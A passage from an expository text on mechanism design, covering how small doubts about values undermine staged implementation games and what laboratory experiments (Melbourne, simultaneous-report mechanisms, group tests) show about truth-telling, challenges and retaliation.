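When both know for certain that the good is worth 14, the buyer's refusal is an empty threat, because he loses 1 by buying and 2 by taking the gamble. If they have slight doubts about the value, refusing can be sensible. The buyer did not expect a challenge, and he may conclude from it that the seller has seen signs of a low value. He then believes that the good is worth 10, in which case he loses 4 by taking the gamble and 5 by buying. The seller expects him to refuse, which would leave her with −2 even if the value is high, so she accepts 10 instead of challenging. The buyer gets a good worth 14 for 10 almost every time the value is high.

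The buyer's explanation is strange, because a seller who had seen signs of a low value would lose more from a failed challenge than one who had not, and so has less reason to make one. But Aghion and colleagues use *sequential equilibrium*, the standard concept for such games, which allows players to explain a surprise as a mistake and does not specify which kind of seller is more likely to make it.

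Their main theorem is that if a game with finitely many stages and messages implements a rule that is not monotonic, then some arbitrarily small doubt about the state creates an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) concludes that this result restored monotonicity as the central condition.

The theorem shows that small doubts affect the neighbours' two aims differently, although staged games had seemed to make both equally easy. The surplus optimum with fixed payments is monotonic, so the neighbours can still reach it when they are slightly unsure. Chen and colleagues show that their 2022 finite mechanism with fines survives small doubts of every kind. An equal division of the gain is not monotonic when the playground may be worth 3, 6 or 9 to Ana, so any staged game that achieves it has a bad equilibrium under some small doubt.

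### Who is unsure, and about what

Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, object that the theorem's conclusion is too broad. Firms often pay more to workers who have better offers elsewhere, a rule that is not monotonic yet seems to work well in practice. In their example, a firm offers a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or refuses. Workers with a good alternative refuse the low wage and the others accept it, so the firm should offer the high wage only to workers with a good alternative.

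If the worker knows what his alternative is worth and the firm is nearly sure, the firm offers what it thinks he will accept. The firm is occasionally wrong, but no other equilibrium appears. If the firm knows and the worker is only nearly sure, there is an equilibrium in which every worker gets the high wage. A worker who receives a low offer takes it as a sign that his alternative is good, and refuses. Eccles and Wegner prove that, with two players who move in turn, any game with two moves still works under small doubts if both players are certain of their own preferences. Games with more moves often fail under such doubts.

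Suppose that the playground is worth 6 to Ana, that Dan's consent costs her 2, and that she is 99 per cent sure that Ben's costs 2 rather than 3.5. If she offers Ben slightly more than 2, she gains nearly 2 almost every time. If she offers him 3.5, she always gains 0.5. So she makes the low offer, and the group builds the right thing 99 per cent of the time.

Aghion and colleagues also draw a lesson for the dispute about contracts and ownership. Suppose a seller can work to raise the chance that her good is worth 14 to a buyer instead of 10, and only the buyer learns which it is. If she owns the good and can sell it elsewhere for 10, she can ask him for just under 14. He pays if it is worth 14 to him, and otherwise she sells it elsewhere. She therefore receives almost the full return on her work without using a message game or knowing the value. If she had nowhere else to sell, she would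 have to charge 10 to be sure of a sale, and she would have no reason to work.

### Members who must pay to learn the state

Ben and Dan might have to make an effort to learn how strong Ana's need is. Pei and Strulovici (2024), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, study a planner who relies on such people. For example, a company's chief executive asks two experts whether a contract is sound or flawed. Reviewing it takes each of them effort, and nobody can check their reports.

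Suppose a review costs 1 and 40 per cent of contracts are sound. The obvious scheme pays each expert a bonus of 3 if their reports agree and decides the contract by coin toss if they disagree. If the other expert is honest, an expert who reviews the contract earns 3 − 1 = 2. An expert who says "flawed" without reading the contract earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Honest review is therefore an equilibrium.

The mechanism fails if there is a small chance that one expert has a strong private interest in rejecting the contract. That expert will always say "flawed". The other expert may suspect this and say "flawed" too, in order to match. The first expert, even if unbiased, may suspect that the second has such suspicions, and so on. Pei and Strulovici construct a case in which each expert always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other will say "flawed" regardless of the contract's quality.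 In the only equilibrium, both say "flawed" without reading anything, however small the original chance of bias.

Their remedy is to treat rejection as the status quo and to pay more for agreement on the less likely report. The company signs only if both experts say "sound". Each gets 2 if both say "flawed", 8 if both say "sound", and nothing if they disagree. Consider an expert who thinks there is an even chance that the other will say "flawed" regardless and otherwise will report honestly:

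| | Reviews the contract | Says "flawed" unread |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3 for any agreement | 1.4 | **2.4** |
| Bonus of 2 for "flawed", 8 for "sound" | **1.8** | 1.6 |

Under the second scheme, an expert needs a much stronger suspicion before giving up on the review, so the suspicion spreads only a short way. An expert who wants the company to sign cannot make that happen alone, because the other can still block a flawed contract.

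Some biased experts may also be unable to review contracts. For them, Pei and Strulovici add a third message, a confession of bias in favour of signing. It has the same effect on the contract as "sound", but the expert who sends it gets a smaller bonus, paid whenever the other expert does not say "sound". An expert who could not review the contract then does better by confessing than by pretending to know whether it is sound. With this message, the scheme works for any small chance of bias or incompetence, as long as sound and flawed contracts are not exactly equally common.

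However, Pei and Strulovici require only that one good equilibrium exist. With bonuses of 2 and 8, there is also an equilibrium in which both experts say "sound" every time without reading anything. Each would earn 8, compared with an average of 3.4 for honest work, and the company would sign every flawed contract. Maskin's theory was meant to rule out bad equilibria like this one, which the experts prefer to the good one.

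If the experts don't care what the company does, every finite mechanism has an equilibrium in which nobody learns the state, such as whether a contract is sound. If nobody else has reviewed the contract, nobody else's message depends on whether it is sound. An expert who reviews it learns something that affects neither their own preferences nor the messages they will face, so the review is a waste of effort. Pei and Strulovici show that the same holds for experts who do care, if learning costs more than a certain amount, and that larger bonuses do not help.

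They also identify a case in which the planner can avoid the problem by relying on one member who can easily learn the state and whose own preferences change with it in the right direction. Ana is such a member, because she knows her own need and would pay 4 for the playground only if that need is strong. Offering her that price works even if Ben and Dan have never thought about her need. The canonical mechanism with three informed members requires Ben and Dan to know Ana's need, which is not necessary to reach the surplus optimum.

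### Guns at a knife fight

In a 2009 laboratory experiment at the University of Melbourne, Fehr and colleagues tested a staged game of the kind Maskin and Tirole proposed. In all, 280 students took part in the main version and its variants. Each played either a buyer or a seller throughout and had a new partner every round.

The seller chose between low effort, which cost 30 points and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. The pair's joint gain was therefore 140 with high effort and 90 with low effort. Both players saw the good's value. The buyer then reported a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and the price rose with the report. If the seller challenged the report, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than the reported value. If he bought it, the seller received the fine on top of the price.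 If he refused, the seller also paid 250 and the good was destroyed.

In theory, the seller makes the high effort, the buyer reports 260 and each earns 70. The payoffs after high effort show what the theory requires of them:

| Buyer's report and what follows | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 260, no challenge | 70 | 70 |
| 240, no challenge | 85 | 55 |
| 240, challenge, buyer buys | −235 | 375 |
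| 240, challenge, buyer refuses | −250 | −370 |

Most buyers understated the value by a small amount, like the 240 in the table, and sellers seldom challenged them. The last two rows show why. A challenged buyer has already lost the fine, and by refusing the second offer he gives up another 15 but makes the seller 745 worse off. Buyers refused in 80 per cent of cases. After a report of 240, a seller gains from a challenge only if the buyer is more than 57 per cent likely to accept the second offer, so sellers were right not to challenge and buyers were right to expect to get away with small lies.

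Random mistakes do not explain the refusals, because confused buyers would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Fehr and colleagues think the buyers were retaliating against a challenge they saw as hostile, even though they had lied. Two weeks before the experiment, the subjects filled in a questionnaire about how readily they punish unkind acts, and buyers strongly inclined to punish were significantly more likely to tell small lies. This fits the explanation, since buyers who know they would retaliate can expect sellers to fear it.

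After ten rounds, the players could choose to drop the mechanism. In theory, dropping it lowers the buyer's payoff from 70 to 50 and the seller's from 70 to 40, so both should have kept it. In most cases, at least one chose to drop it.

Two variants did little better. In one, the buyer paid a lower price for an honest report, so he had less to gain by lying. Small lies became less common and challenges more common, but refusals remained frequent. Some buyers overstated the value for fear that the seller would challenge a true report. Only 35 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism when they had the choice. In the other variant, the fine was much smaller but still large enough in theory. Buyers told the truth only 34.5 per cent of the time, and many told large lies and accepted the fine. After small lies, 65 per cent still refused the second offer. In this variant, 36 per cent of pairs kept the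 mechanism.

The published article, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), adds a redesigned game. The game still relies on people's wish to retaliate, but its terms make a seller feel wronged exactly when she ought to challenge a lie. For example, if a report of 240 brought a price of only 100, a seller who had spent 120 on the good would lose 20 by staying silent, and might well prefer to challenge even at some risk. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

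The scheme may fail even without retaliation. In a 2017 experiment, Aghion and colleagues found many lies even when both players knew the value exactly, and a substantial share of the liars had a low opinion of their partners' rationality. This makes sense given the numbers in the earlier scheme. A buyer who lies gains 4 if the seller lets it pass and loses 1 if she challenges, so lying is profitable if the buyer thinks more than one seller in five will fail to challenge. A seller who hears the lie should let it pass if she thinks more than about 29 per cent of buyers will make the wrong choice after a challenge. Moderate mistrust on either side is therefore enough to make honest play unwise.

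When Aghion and colleagues made the players slightly unsure of the value, lies became more frequent and more persistent, as the 2012 theory would suggest. But many people also lied when they were certain of the value, so that theory explains only part of the failure.

### Reporting at the same time

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, designed the simultaneous-report mechanism, a game that keeps the test but removes the challenge. In a simple version for the buyer and the seller, both report the buyer's value at the same moment. If they agree, he buys at that value. If they disagree, he pays a fine of 15 and chooses between buying at 6 and an even chance of getting the good for free. His choice shows whose report was right, because he buys only if the good is worth 14 to him. If it supports the seller's report, she receives his fine. If not, she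 also pays 15, and neither of them receives the fines.

Assuming that the buyer chooses what he prefers in the test, and that the good is worth nothing to the seller, her payoffs are:

| Value and seller's report | Buyer reports 14 | Buyer reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 14: seller reports 14 | **14** | **21** |
| Worth 14: seller reports 10 | −9 | 10 |
| Worth 10: seller reports 14 | 14 | −15 |
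| Worth 10: seller reports 10 | **15** | **10** |

The seller does best to tell the truth whatever the buyer reports. If the buyer expects this, he also tells the truth to avoid the fine. Chen, Holden and colleagues show that mechanisms of this type can implement any rule that names one outcome for each state, without the full assumptions of subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players need only begin by expecting one another to reason sensibly, and they may draw any conclusion from an unexpected move.

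The game also works when the seller is only 99 per cent sure of the value. In the staged scheme, she hears "10" before she decides, and she may trust the buyer's statement more than her own impression. Here she hears nothing beforehand, so she relies on her own impression. If she thinks the value is 14, an honest report gains her at least 11 in the likely case and costs her at most 25 in the unlikely one, so honesty is still best. The buyer is honest for the same reason as before. When the seller's impression is wrong, one time in a hundred, both of them pay a fine.

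This protection works only if the buyer is sure of his own value. If he is not, both could always report 10, and he could treat an unexpected "14" as a mistake by a seller who had seen signs of a low value. He would then choose the gamble and she would pay the fine, so she would not report 14. Some failure of this kind must occur, because the 2012 theorem applies to every finite game that implements a non-monotonic rule.

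Simultaneous reports also make retaliation less of a threat. In the staged scheme, if every buyer who lies would also retaliate, no seller should ever challenge, even if most buyers are honest. A seller who reports simultaneously doesn't know whether she is facing a liar. In the version above, she still does best to report 14 truthfully as long as slightly more than half of the buyers are honest. A buyer may also be less inclined to see her report as an attack, since she made it without knowing what he would say.

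In the laboratory, Chen, Holden and colleagues found that the mechanism did well at inducing honesty, whether or not the players knew the value exactly. It led to more truth-telling and higher efficiency than various rival mechanisms. It also gave buyers and sellers a reason to invest when each side's investment was at risk. Unlike the subjects in Melbourne, these subjects were willing to use the mechanism when they had a choice.

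### Groups and long chains of reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from pairs, for whom Maskin's canonical mechanism does not work. In 2003, Antonio Cabrales, Gary Charness and Luis Corchón tested that mechanism with groups of three people, using three outcomes, three states and a choice of three numbers. The groups reached the intended outcome in a large majority of cases, despite the numbers game that theorists dislike. Fining members who dissented without good reason improved the result.

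Other experiments have tested games that need longer reasoning. Fehr and colleagues cite two studies of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, which splits a decision into many small ones. Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas found in 1996 that versions with eight and twelve steps did worse than a version with four, although in theory the four-step version gave people too little reason to be honest. With Elena Katok, they later concluded that people reason through only a few steps, which is why Fehr and colleagues limited their own game to two. If that conclusion is right, the list of 1,000 statements about Ana's need would fail, because people would have to reason through it one statement at a time.

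Experimenters have also tested several games for supplying public goods, the setting closest to the playground example. Fehr and colleagues report that three studies of one of these, the Groves-Ledyard game, emphasize *supermodularity*, meaning that a higher message from one player makes a higher message more attractive to the others. Supermodularity helps players who adjust their messages from round to round reach stable choices, and it improved the supply of the public good.

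Brown and colleagues note that experimental subjects often fail to play their dominant strategies in second-price auctions and in two well-known procedures for assigning people to places, such as pupils to schools. One reason may be that most strategy-proof rules also have many other Nash equilibria, like the unanimous vote for a playground that two of the neighbours do not want. *Secure Implementation Experiments* compares a strategy-proof mechanism that has many such equilibria with one that has no bad equilibria, and subjects played their dominant strategies more often in the second. Ruling out bad equilibria therefore seems to matter even when honesty is a dominant strategy.

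### What a laboratory trade can show about a group

The Melbourne experiment was in some ways an easy test of the mechanism. Its designers chose prices that would give both sides the same payoff, because people tend to like equal shares. They let a buyer keep most of the gain from accepting the second offer, and they used only two levels of effort. They argue that a mechanism that fails here is even more likely to fail in a complicated contract.

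The test was hard in other ways. The partners were strangers who would not meet again, with no lawyers to advise them and no reputation to protect. Many of the failures began with small lies, which were possible only because the buyer could report values that the good never had. The designers included these values because a real contract would have to cover many possible values. If the buyer could report only 120 or 260, as in the playground example, where Ana's need is either mild or strong, nobody could misreport the value by just 20. The laboratory also could not take much money from anyone. The subjects had a show-up fee to cover their losses, whereas a fine in a real contract could ruin a firm. Large fines might make people more careful, or might make them refuse to sign.

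The results also do not carry over easily from pairs to groups. With three or more members, the planner can usually tell whose report differs from the others, and the fines can stay in the group. But a challenge among neighbours may have consequences outside the mechanism's control. In Melbourne, a buyer could retaliate only by refusing an offer. If Ben exposes Ana's false report, she can refuse to speak to him for years, and he knows this when he decides whether to challenge. Mechanisms in which Ben doesn't have to accuse anyone, such as simultaneous reports or a price on the playground, avoid part of this problem.

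Experimenters create the state themselves. They tell both players, for example, that a good is worth 260 points and pay them accordingly, so the players share a common scale and know each other's values exactly. Laboratory experiments are therefore good for testing rules that maximise total money value. They can't show whether a group could find the option with the largest sum of utilities, because an experimenter who assigns Ana 6 points and Ben 2 has already decided how their utilities compare.
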